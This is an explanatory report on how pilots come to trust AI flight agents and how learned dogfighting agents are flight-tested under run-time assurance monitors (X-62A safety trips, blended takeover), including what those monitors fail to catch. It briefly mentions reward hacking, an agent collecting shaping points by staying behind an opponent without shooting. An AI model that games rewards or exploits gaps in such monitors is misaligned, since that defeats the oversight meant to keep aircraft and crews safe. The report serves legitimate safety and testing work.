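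Pilots complained more about nuisance activations in the second year, but their trust still rose. By the third year, engineers had a fix on the way, and pilots understood the problem well enough to predict it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) also found in the first-year interviews that activations didn't damage the system's reputation, and that pilots often attributed its faults to hardware. Blaming the hardware protects trust in the software, and it is reasonable if the hardware is at fault. With a learned agent, pilots would find it much harder to tell whether the hardware or the software was at fault.

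The field study can't separate the causes of the rise in trust. Rescues, training, growing familiarity and technical improvements all happened over the same period, and the Air Force had no comparable group of pilots who went without one of them. Fewer pilots also took part each year, so some of the rise could be due to which pilots stayed in the study.

It is also unclear whether very high trust was warranted. Ho and colleagues judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately in the first year, with a healthy scepticism, but found that the chevrons might change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues had worried about this, because a pilot who can see exactly how close the system is to taking over may be tempted to fly lower or more aggressively. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, in which they dive to fire at targets on the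 ground. This may be a sensible use of good information, or it may cancel some of the safety that the system was meant to add. Comparing accident rates for similar strafing runs with and without the chevrons would help show which is true.

AI agents will probably earn trust more slowly than Auto-GCAS did. An unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died without the system, so its contribution is clear. When a radar agent finds a launcher, the pilot might have found it anyway. Auto-GCAS also acts rarely and briefly, when the pilot has no better option. But an agent that flies a dogfight makes choices continually, and a good pilot may disagree with many of them.

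### Watching an agent fly a dogfight

In its Air Combat Evolution programme, DARPA wanted a pilot to run the wider mission while software handled the details of a dogfight. It planned to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust (DARPA, *ACE*). Some of the trust data came from the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (University of Iowa, *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting*, 2021). The laboratory flies L-29 jet trainers, which are useful for testing autonomy because a pilot aboard adds a margin of safety (The War Zone, *Skunk Works tests sees AI-enabled L-29 jets fly mock air-to-air mission*).

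In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, nine evaluation pilots took part in nine live-flight scenarios. They did a mission-management task while monitoring an agent presented as flying their own aircraft in a dogfight. The two tasks competed for the pilots' attention, so how they divided it could indicate how much they trusted the agent. In the briefing *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), an Air Force test commander, describes the same approach, with an eye tracker mounted in the helmet.

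The researchers found three possible indicators of trust, which they checked against traditional questionnaires: how pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it, and how heavy their mental workload was. They couldn't yet classify the trust they measured as appropriate, too high or too low. A pilot who hardly looks at the agent is using her attention well if the agent is flying well but is in danger if it isn't, and the eye tracker records the same thing in both cases. The sample was also small, and its nine evaluation pilots were probably better than most at monitoring unfamiliar software.

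Disengagements are just as ambiguous. Javorsek noted that developers of self-driving cars measure miles per disengagement, and he proposed hours per disengagement for combat aircraft. Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes in 20 hours. A pilot who catches all ten disengages it every two hours on average, while a less attentive pilot who catches only four disengages it every five. The agent's score is more than twice as high with the less attentive pilot, even though it made the same number of mistakes.

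Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, went further and tried to change how pilots divided their attention. The pilots flew in an aircraft that performed real combat manoeuvres while simulated agents appeared to control it. They did other combat tasks, with and without a new system for guiding their attention, while Smith and Schnell measured their gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, the pilots did better at their tasks, trusted the agents more and had a lower workload.

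This is good evidence that such a system can help a busy pilot get more done. But all three improvements could also appear if the system led pilots to neglect the agent. A pilot who never checks the agent has more time for other tasks and less to think about, at least until the agent makes a mistake. The improvement in calibration would be clearer if pilots with the attention system also caught more of the agent's errors without interrupting it more often when it was right.

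### Why higher trust can be worse

Okamura and Yamada devised a test that helps distinguish more trust from better-calibrated trust. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents it as a comparison of three probabilities: the pilot's chance of succeeding alone, the agent's chance of succeeding, and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance. The pilot overtrusts the agent if she thinks it is more likely to succeed than she is when it is actually less likely, and undertrusts it if she makes the opposite mistake.

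Suppose a pilot would win 60 percent of a certain kind of dogfight and thinks the agent would win 50 percent. A new display raises her estimate to 70 percent, so she now lets the agent fly. If the agent actually wins 80 percent of these fights, the display has helped correct an estimate that was too low. If it wins 40 percent, the display has led her to give control to an agent that fights worse than she does. A trust questionnaire could show the same increase in trust in both cases.

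The test misses some dangerous overestimates. Suppose the agent wins 80 percent of fights but the pilot believes it wins 99 percent. She is right to let it fly, so by this test she doesn't overtrust it. But she may stop watching for the one fight in five it will lose.

Better automation can also leave its operator less able to step in. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* describes a flight-simulator experiment in which people who weren't pilots worked with an automated pilot on a naval reconnaissance mission. One version of the autopilot followed waypoints and relied on the person to steer around enemy ships that could damage the aircraft. The other avoided the ships by itself. Missions took longer with the second version, but it reduced damage, which gave people good reason to trust it more. However, according to a 2024 presentation of the experiment, only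 44.4 percent of participants passed a question about their awareness of the situation when they used it, compared with 70.3 percent for the simpler version.

### Showing how confident the machine is

One way to calibrate trust is to display the machine's confidence in each decision, so the operator knows which to check. The F-16 simulator study by Scielzo and Lin shows what happens when the display is wrong. Pilots and novices directed drones against air defences in missions of up to 15 minutes, each with five radar signals, some from real targets and some from decoys. The software combined the drones' sensor readings into a score from 0 to 100 percent for each signal and recommended an attack if the score was above 80 percent. The researchers controlled whether the scores were accurate, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

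Participants trusted the machine more in missions where its scores were accurate, either throughout or at first. Their average trust rating in those missions was 3.82 on the five-point CONS scale, compared with 2.37 in missions where the scores were misleading throughout or at first. They also followed more of the recommendations and identified more of the signals correctly. In two missions the accuracy changed partway through, from accurate to misleading in one and the reverse in the other. Trust didn't change significantly in either mission and stayed near the level set by the early scores. A pilot who responded the same way would trust the machine too much just after an enemy found a way to fool its sensors.

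Participants could check a score by opening the readings from each drone, but they still identified fewer signals correctly when the scores were bad. Their trust seemed to start over in each mission, perhaps because the system had been so inconsistent. This might not happen in a squadron that had used the same software successfully for a year.

The simulator study has some weaknesses. CAE USA, the training company where both researchers worked, paid for the study and had developed the drone interface. The pilots were also 17 years older than the novices on average, so differences between the two groups may reflect age as well as flying experience. Most importantly for confidence displays, every participant saw the scores, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

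The best evidence that these displays help comes from other research. Taylor cites an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which people calibrated their trust better when they saw a continually updated display of the system's confidence than when they were given only its overall reliability. In another experiment, Okamura and Yamada found that people calibrated their trust better with any of four kinds of cue than with none. They recommended showing a cue only when the person's trust was clearly wrong.

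Taylor's company, SoarTech, built such cues for a dogfight in virtual reality. One estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and another showed whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position. Pilots found the second one useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The estimate of winning was hard to compute and would be useful only if it were reliable. The agent also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. The pilots' early reactions don't show whether the cues led them to take over at better moments.

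A confidence score needs to be tested separately before anyone relies on it. About 80 percent of the signals scored at 80 percent should turn out to be targets, in bad weather and under jamming as well as on average. If they don't, showing the score may do more harm than showing only a recommendation, because operators may take a precise number as a reason not to check.

Scoring each machine separately seems worthwhile. The Air Force psychologist Joseph Lyons studied thirteen experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator and found that one unreliable drone didn't lower their trust in the other three drones in its group, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. The pilots could apparently keep track of which drone was at fault, although that may be harder with forty drones than with four.

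### Explanations and the right to refuse

Many designers expect people to trust a machine more appropriately if it explains what it is doing. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025) with 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Working on a computer, the aviators had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel, all at the same time. When a model predicted that the workload would be too high, the software either took over some of the tasks or suggested a handoff and waited for the aviator to act, depending on the session. In some sessions the aviators saw the state of the automation and the reasons for its actions, and in others they saw much less.

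The explanations raised workload and made the aviators worse at understanding the situation. Trust didn't show a statistically significant rise, though an experiment with only 24 people could have missed a modest one. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving the extra information off by default during demanding flying and letting aviators call it up. The chevrons in the F-16 suggest that a display can explain something without adding much work. They show only how soon the system will act, and they appear where the pilot is already looking.

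Voluntary handoffs worked much better than explanations. When aviators could decide whether to hand over a task, they understood the situation better and spent less time watching tasks the software was doing. Vogl and colleagues treat this reduced monitoring as a sign of calibrated trust, but people who trust a machine too much also stop watching it. The evidence would be stronger if the aviators had monitored less when the automation was reliable and more when it wasn't.

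F-16 pilots trust Auto-GCAS even though it takes control without the pilot's permission. Waiting for permission would defeat its purpose, since the pilot may be unconscious. Pilots will probably accept forced handoffs that are rare, brief and clearly necessary. An agent that took over the radar whenever the pilot seemed too busy would be less likely to meet those conditions.

A method that raises reported trust may not change what operators do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators a similar set of computer tasks, with automation that was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. Neither the aviators' general trust in technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept its prompts when their workload was high, and they more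 often chose to hand over the tracking and fuel tasks, which needed constant adjustment. Greater use of the automation was associated with better scores, but not with lower perceived workload.

Ranes and colleagues tested only 17 people, so they could easily have missed a weak link between trust and use. Still, their result is a reason for caution about building trust with a lecture and measuring success with a questionnaire. Both Army experiments also used simple desktop tasks in which nobody could crash, so they are better evidence of how people divide their attention than of how they behave in danger.

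### Practice with the machine and its failures

The field study of Auto-GCAS offers the strongest military evidence that practice builds trust. In the second year, instructors told pilots to use PARS, a recovery system they could trigger themselves, during training. This let them feel the manoeuvre without being about to hit the ground. According to Lyons, it made the automatic system more familiar, and pilots who used PARS in operations came to trust Auto-GCAS more. However, the pilots were practising with a system that worked properly.

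The case for practice with failures rests mostly on theory and civilian research. Webb and Hunt recommend telling people before a mission where a robot may fail, but leave open whether this works best hours, days or weeks ahead. They cite an experiment in which information given to people beforehand changed how trustworthy they found a chatbot. This shows that a briefing can change trust, but not that it helps a soldier catch a robot's mistakes. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, cites a more encouraging finding from Desai and colleagues that operators adjusted their trust to a robot's observed reliability within about 20 interactions, though how well they did so depended on clear feedback. A pilot could get 20 interactions with a radar agent in a day or two of simulator training, but in combat she might never find out which of the agent's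 choices were wrong.

An armed force could test failure training fairly cheaply by giving two groups of pilots the same number of simulator hours and letting only one group see the agent fail in fog, under jamming and near the edge of its patrol area. Both groups would then face those failures and some new ones. The new failures matter most, because pilots who have only memorised a list of faults may trust the agent too much when nothing on the list is happening.

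Introducing automation gradually is another form of practice. Javorsek pointed out that carmakers release driver aids one at a time, so drivers can build trust as they see each one work. He thought the Air Force was largely skipping this stage by going straight to full autonomy in combat, with very few test aircraft, although he said this was changing. The history of Auto-GCAS partly supports his view, since the system does one narrow job and was in service for about three years before everyone trusted it. It doesn't show that trust in one feature prepares pilots for the next, and a pilot's well-earned confidence in a system that avoids the ground is a poor guide to whether a different system can win a dogfight.

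In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues measured team trust during live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, with crews who operated crewed vehicles together with armed, uncrewed ones. The exercise assessed what such teams could do at the time and didn't compare ways to train them.

### Repairing trust after an error

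Most experiments on trust repair come from civilian laboratories. They usually test methods borrowed from human relationships, in which the robot apologises, denies the fault, explains it or promises to do better. Kalluri cites Esterwood and Robert, who found that none of these methods fully restored people's view of a robot's trustworthiness after three violations. He also cites an experiment by Tower and Brooks, in which people kept 41 percent more trust in a robot that acknowledged a failure unprompted than in one that explained itself only afterwards.

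These experiments usually count restored trust as a success, but restoring trust is the wrong goal if the robot still has the fault. In Kalluri's own computer simulation, which involved no human participants, the scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust, 73.2 on the model's scale, although the team completed only 33.4 percent of its tasks. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust, at 38.2. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how people learn, so they show that trust may not match performance, but not how often this happens.

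After early errors in Auto-GCAS made F-16 pilots uncertain about it, Lyons found that technical information and knowing what had caused the errors helped most to restore their trust. Engineers used the results of the field study to improve the system, and the pilots could see for themselves whether it got better. This is only one case, and the system's rescues were also building trust at the time, but explaining errors and fixing them is a sounder model for armed forces than apologizing.

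This kind of repair will be harder with learned agents, because engineers who retrain an agent to stop one mistake may not be able to tell pilots what else has changed.

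## Testing learning software safely in flight

Engineers have to flight-test a retrained agent without proof that it will always behave well. They can limit the damage it does when it misbehaves, and give it more freedom only after it has performed well with less. The best-documented case is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that also ran the trust experiments in L-29 jets. Between 2020 and 2023, ACE progressed from simulated dogfights to mock combat in the air between an AI-flown jet and a crewed F-16.

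Engineers tested the agents in four steps. The agents first fought in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Engineers then ran them on real aircraft hardware on the ground. After that, the agents flew a real jet against simulated opponents, and finally against a real, crewed aircraft. Each step made one more part of the fight real, so if an agent began to behave oddly, the engineers had some idea where to look for the cause.

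### The simulated dogfights of 2020

ACE grew out of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which eight teams built agents to fight one another in simulated F-16s. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran the contest and trained practice opponents for the teams. Like MuZero, the laboratory's best agent learned by playing against earlier versions of itself. It faced the more skilled versions more often, and the training program saved a new copy of the agent whenever it won often enough.

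A dogfight produces a score only at the end, so an agent has trouble learning which of its many maneuvers helped. Designers can award extra points earlier, perhaps for getting behind the opponent, but an agent may then collect those points in unintended ways, for instance by staying behind the opponent and never shooting. The laboratory preferred to start its agent on easy fights and gradually make them harder.

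In the August 2020 final, an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an F-16 weapons-school graduate with the call sign "Banger", mostly with very accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first flew at each other. Banger survived those early passes only in the fifth fight.

The conditions favoured the agent. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the top agents had "perfect state information", so they always knew exactly where the opponent was and what it was doing. A real pilot has to work this out from sensors and by looking over her shoulder. Banger fought in a virtual-reality headset, and GTRI, whose team also competed, pointed out that fighter pilots don't typically train that way. A head-on gun attack is also much less dangerous in a simulator, because a collision kills nobody. The contest showed that reinforcement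 learning could produce excellent flying and shooting when the agent had perfect information, but it couldn't show who would win in real aircraft.

### Getting an agent ready to fly

The early simulations also left out the limits on how much load the airframe can take, and the agents consistently beat human pilots in them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team added those limits before any agent flew a real aeroplane. An agent that has learned to win with turns that would break the aeroplane may need to relearn a good deal.

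Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, required its agents to reach certain scores before they flew. According to the company's *Autonomy for the World*, an agent had to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 percent of the fights it began with the advantage, and lose fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. The company also scored the agents on how smoothly they flew. Such thresholds help reject bad agents, but a 90 percent score depends on how good the simulated opponents are.

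Hardware-in-the-loop tests came next, in which the agent runs on the aircraft's real computers while a simulator simulates the flight. These tests can catch faults unrelated to tactics. For example, if the aircraft is rolling at 180 degrees per second and its computer delivers each measurement a tenth of a second late, the aircraft has rolled 18 degrees further than the agent's data shows. An agent trained without any delay may keep overcorrecting.

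DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones before putting them in a full-sized jet, but it skipped that step. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more. The drones would have been cheap to lose and had nobody aboard. The case for skipping them depended on the safety equipment of the jet, which was an unusual aircraft.

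### The X-62A and its safety trips

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Experimental software can fly it while a safety pilot sits in the cockpit, ready to take over. An upgrade also let it take commands from AI agents.

The upgrade did not change the aircraft's "safety trips". The Air Current reports that this system, which dates from the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every test had been rated low risk, no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. That rating depended on the safety equipment, not on how well the agents performed.

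### Run-time assurance step by step

Safety trips are a form of run-time assurance. The method works roughly like this, many times a second:

1. The agent proposes a command, such as holding the present heading.
2. A monitor uses a simple model of the aircraft to predict where the command will take it.
3. The monitor checks whether a prepared backup manoeuvre, started from there, would keep the aircraft within its limits on altitude, load and separation from other aircraft.
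4. If so, the agent's command goes through. If not, a trusted controller flies the backup manoeuvre until it is safe to return control to the agent or a pilot.

The third step matters because a command can be harmless in itself and still leave no room to recover. Suppose an agent is flying at 200 metres per second straight at a boundary, and the backup manoeuvre is a level turn at a 60-degree bank. The turn's radius is the speed squared divided by the product of gravity and the tangent of the bank angle, or 200² ÷ (9.8 × 1.73), which is about 2,360 metres. Rolling into the turn takes two seconds, or another 400 metres, so the aircraft needs 2,760 metres in all. At 3,000 metres from the boundary, the agent proposes to fly straight for another second. That would leave 2,800 metres, so the monitor allows it. When the agent proposes this again, only 2,600 metres would remain, so the trusted controller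 starts the turn.

The method is especially useful for learned software because the monitor works without any information about how the agent functions or why it is flying straight on. Engineers only have to understand the monitor and the backup manoeuvre, which are much simpler than the agent.

### Taking over gradually

A sudden switch can be violent, and it ends whatever the aircraft was doing. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It blends the two sets of commands:

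command = (1 − λ) × pilot's input + λ × backup's input, where λ = e^(−β × margin)

The margin measures how much room the backup manoeuvre would leave, and β sets how sharply the system takes over. With plenty of room, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

Suppose the margin is measured in seconds and β is 1. The pilot commands a roll towards a boundary at 30 degrees per second, and the backup commands a roll away from it at the same rate. With a margin of one second, λ is 0.37 and the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary, at about 8 degrees per second. With a margin of half a second, λ is 0.61 and the aircraft rolls away at about 6 degrees per second. Averaging two opposite commands with fixed weights can send an aircraft straight into a storm. This blend avoids that problem because the backup's command always outweighs the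 pilot's once the margin is small enough.

Over five flights, a human pilot tried to exceed limits on load, altitude and position. The system passed all 14 test points. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in one test, and in others it turned the aircraft away from a forbidden area while the pilot steered towards it. The load went over its limit by fractions of a G because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept trying to descend below the minimum altitude. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control away from the pilot, but chose not to.

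A pilot who deliberately tries to breach the limits is a demanding test, although an agent might issue commands faster and in stranger patterns. The flights also did not test collision avoidance with other aircraft, which matters most in a dogfight. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, a 2024 study, tested this in simulations where a network trained by reinforcement learning flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft. Avoiding an aircraft is harder than avoiding a boundary because the other pilot may turn the same way.

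### What run-time assurance misses

An agent can lose a fight without approaching any safety limit. If it makes a gentle turn at a safe altitude that puts an enemy right behind it, the monitor will not intervene. Run-time assurance also would not have stopped the U-2 agent ARTUµ from pointing its radar at the wrong patch of ground.

The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. If the altimeter reads 1,000 feet too high, the monitor will allow a dive it should stop. It enforces only the limits somebody thought to include. In some of the 2024 tests, the X-62A lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the angle of the nose to help prevent this.

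The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a monitor that would also check whether the aircraft is in a situation that was rare in training, or whether a tiny change in the input would sharply change the agent's output. These checks could catch an agent that can't handle its situation before the aircraft reaches a physical limit. They wouldn't catch a bad choice in a familiar situation, and building them requires detailed knowledge of the agent, which makes the method less simple.

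The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends putting a run-time assurance "wrapper" around the software in tests, but warns that defining the safety boundary is a significant challenge. A safe altitude, for example, depends on the combination of speed, dive angle and bank. The wrapper also needs testing. According to the guidebook, testers must verify that the monitor detects trouble in time, that switching works in both directions, and that the backup can do the job it takes over. They must also look for harmful behaviour that appears only when the parts interact. If the backup is a person, fatigue and reaction time also affect the system's safety.

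### The first flights, in December 2022

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, on 12 flights over 16 days. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that two programmes shared the aircraft. ACE's agents dogfought at close range, and agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory practised fighting beyond visual range. All the opponents were simulated, so an agent that misjudged a pass could not collide with its opponent.

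Engineers could swap one programme's agent for the other's in minutes. They could also update an agent with data from a flight and fly it again within hours, which an official said the safety trips made possible. Without them, each new version might have needed its own safety review.

Hefron said that the flights ran into no major issues but did show "some differences" from the simulations. He didn't say what they were.

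### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A fought a real, piloted F-16. The team began with the agent on the defensive, then let it attack, and ended with the two aircraft flying nose to nose (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Starting on defence makes sense because the human attacker decides how close to get and can break off, whereas safety in a nose-to-nose pass depends on both the human and the agent.

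The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they flew at Mach 2, but the figure was almost certainly their combined closing speed. At that closing speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in a little over a second. Shield AI's rules called for the fight to stop if the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other or went below 10,000 feet. At 1,000 feet, a safety pilot would have about half a second, too little time to notice a problem and take over. Safe separation therefore depended mainly on how the agent flew and how the team had set up the fight.

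Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. An official quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* said the agents never broke the training rules that human pilots follow in mock combat. This is an achievement, since dozens of US fighters have collided in such training over the past few decades. But Kohler doesn't report how many times the automatic safety limits tripped, which would show how often the agents came near a limit. That the pilots never took over also depends partly on how readily they would have stepped in.

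### The missing score

DARPA and the Air Force haven't released the number of fights the agents won. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials cited national security. Hefron also argued that asking who won doesn't capture the nuance of the testing. He has a point, because ACE's main aim was to find out whether learning software could fly a fighter safely, and an agent can fly safely and still lose. The team also kept changing the agents, so one overall score would have mixed several versions.

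Still, outsiders can't judge whether the agents were good at dogfighting without a score and some account of the starting positions. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that his company's fighter agent wins 99.9 percent of engagements. He didn't say against whom, and the figure probably comes from simulation, since the programme flew far too few real fights to support it.

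In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it against a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. The ride showed how much confidence the Air Force had in the whole arrangement, including the safety pilot and the safety trips, but one more flight added little as a test of the agent.

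### Where simulation and flight disagreed

Shield AI gives the clearest example of behavior that looked fine in simulation but went wrong in the air. In early flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. They suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built this rule of thumb into the training, and the company reports that the agent's precision and safety improved at the next tests.

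A simulator can mislead an agent in at least two ways. Its physics may be slightly wrong, as with the simplified controls that let the load creep over its limit in the 2024 flights. Better flight data can correct such errors. The scoring may also leave out something people care about, such as how alarming an approach feels to the pilot of the other aircraft. Engineers wouldn't have learned this from more accurate physics, which is a good reason to have pilots in the test.

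Correcting a simulator with flight data helps mostly with the conditions the aircraft has flown in. If all the flights took place in clear desert air over California, the corrected simulator may be no better at predicting what the agent will do in cloud or under jamming.

### Why earlier results expire

Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The War Zone adds that the flights occurred in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, and that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. The line count may understate how much the software changed, since retraining alters an agent without changing its code.

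Frequent changes help development because engineers can fix a fault while everyone remembers it, but they make it harder to build up evidence. If an agent flies ten clean passes on Monday and the engineers retrain it that night to shoot more accurately, those passes are evidence about a different agent from the one that flies on Tuesday. The 21 flights were therefore more like a series of short tests of related agents than one long test of a finished product. The Department of Defense's February guidebook likewise warns that rapid changes make it harder for testers to generalise from particular results.

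Evidence about the unchanged parts does carry forward. Every flight added to the record of the safety trips, whichever agent was flying. Engineers can also rerun old simulated fights with each new agent and look for cases it handles worse than its predecessor. This takes few resources, but it can only find faults that the simulator can reproduce.

The guidebook recommends measuring an agent's worst behaviour separately from its average behaviour. Because a learned agent may fail between two conditions in which it succeeded, testers can look for these failures by using the result of each simulated test to choose the next. If an agent passes 3,000 feet from its opponent at one angle and 2,400 feet at a slightly narrower one, the next test uses an even narrower angle. The search continues until it finds a near miss or has no promising conditions left to test. Finding no near misses this way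 doesn't prove that the agent is safe, but it is better evidence than finding none in the same number of randomly chosen fights.

None of this amounts to certification. James Valpiani, who then ran the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no civil or military process for certifying learned software to control flight-critical systems. The ACE team could fly its agents because a certified aircraft and a qualified pilot could take over from them. Testing software that changes daily can't settle the separate question of how many trials of a finished agent would be enough.

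### From simulated targets to real sensors

The X-62A flights still left out much of what makes combat difficult. The omissions that *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists are real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air-to-air combat. An agent that receives its opponent's exact position has much the same advantage as the winner of the 2020 contest.

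The Test Pilot School has since filled some of these gaps with a project called Have Remy, in which AI agents practised evading missiles. The Aviationist (2026) quotes Lockheed Martin as saying that engineers developed, debugged and tested updates within hours and fed what they learned in flight directly into the agents.

In April 2026, a project called Have Heat gave an agent live data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A, which the agent used to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Using live sensor data is a significant step because a real sensor can lose its target or lock on to the wrong thing. But the company doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether the T-38 tried to escape, so we can't calculate a success rate from the 27 intercepts.

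The school ran a second project, Have Holidays, in the same month. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the project put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The team finished the ground tests for both projects within three months. The X-62A is due to get a new radar next, which would let agents practise with a sensor that enemies can jam.

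The Air Force no longer relies on a single aircraft for these tests. Under a programme called VENOM, it is also converting ordinary F-16s into testbeds for AI. The conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had been flying one of these jets at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA didn't mention an equivalent of the X-62A's 200-odd safety trips. If the converted jets have a simpler safety system, their pilots may have to catch more of the agents' mistakes.

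DARPA plans to use these F-16s in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, in which several AI-flown aircraft will fight together beyond visual range. Monitoring will be harder because the number of distances the monitor must track rises from one with two aircraft to six with four and 28 with eight. A backup turn that takes one aircraft away from danger may also put it in the path of another.

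## Operational testing of the person and the machine together

Operational testers have to find out whether ordinary crews, under stress and against an opponent, do the mission better with an agent than without it. An agent can pass every engineering test and still cause the Air Force to lose more aircraft. For example, it might find launchers faster than a pilot does, but the pilot might spend so long checking its finds that she notices an approaching fighter too late.

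*Should You Rely on That AI* (2024), from the University of Maryland research centre ARLIS, recommends evaluating the human and the machine as one system in the setting where they will work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies were still asking companies for software to test, among other things, whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

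### What the Pentagon's manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It came from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks that the armed services test new weapons properly.

The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including when it operates outside the conditions it was built for. They must also determine whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm, how often the system does things nobody intended, and whether the person and machine are effective as a team.

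Some items on the list are less useful than they sound. One is the "existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", but a crew that badly overtrusts its radar agent would also have that confidence. Another is workload, which the manual defines as how much work the system can handle, so a tester could measure it without finding out how hard the crew is working. Elsewhere the manual calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators, which would help fill this gap.

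The manual is stronger on keeping test data away from developers. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, and it must include situations unlike those in the training data. Otherwise the developers could, even unintentionally, build a system that does well on the test but badly in the field. For a radar agent, the equivalent would be a set of missions its developers have never seen.

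Testing must also continue after the armed forces start using a system. Test plans must state when and how developers will retrain the model and which tests testers will then repeat. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new operational testing. Testers must support ways to detect when incoming data has drifted from the training data, as it might if an enemy started using a new decoy, and ways to return to an earlier version if the current one does not work as intended.

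The manual's biggest limitation is that its first section excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers. It therefore covers a program that labels vehicles in radar images, but not an agent like ARTUµ or Centaur. It also doesn't specify how many trials are enough for any system.

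The manual still seems to be in force, and so does its exclusion of reinforcement learning. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official index of the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense), listed the manual in July 2026 with its original date and no changes.

However, programmes may be able to avoid some of the manual's requirements. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy listed testing among possible "blockers" and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Statute requires operational tests of major weapons, but much of the detail, such as the rule on withheld test data, appears to be only policy.

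A newer instruction could make retesting more routine. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the department now wants to connect operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and release its software. This should work well for rerunning simulated missions after each update. But those runs won't include a tired crew, so someone still has to decide which updates are big enough to retest with crews.

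### A sample test of a shared radar

A test could give 24 ordinary squadron crews an agent that shares their radar, as ARTUµ did on the U-2, except that these crews could override it. In linked simulators, each crew would have to find ten hidden launchers and survive against fighters flown by human opponents. The opponents would practise against the agent beforehand, because a real enemy would eventually learn how it behaves.

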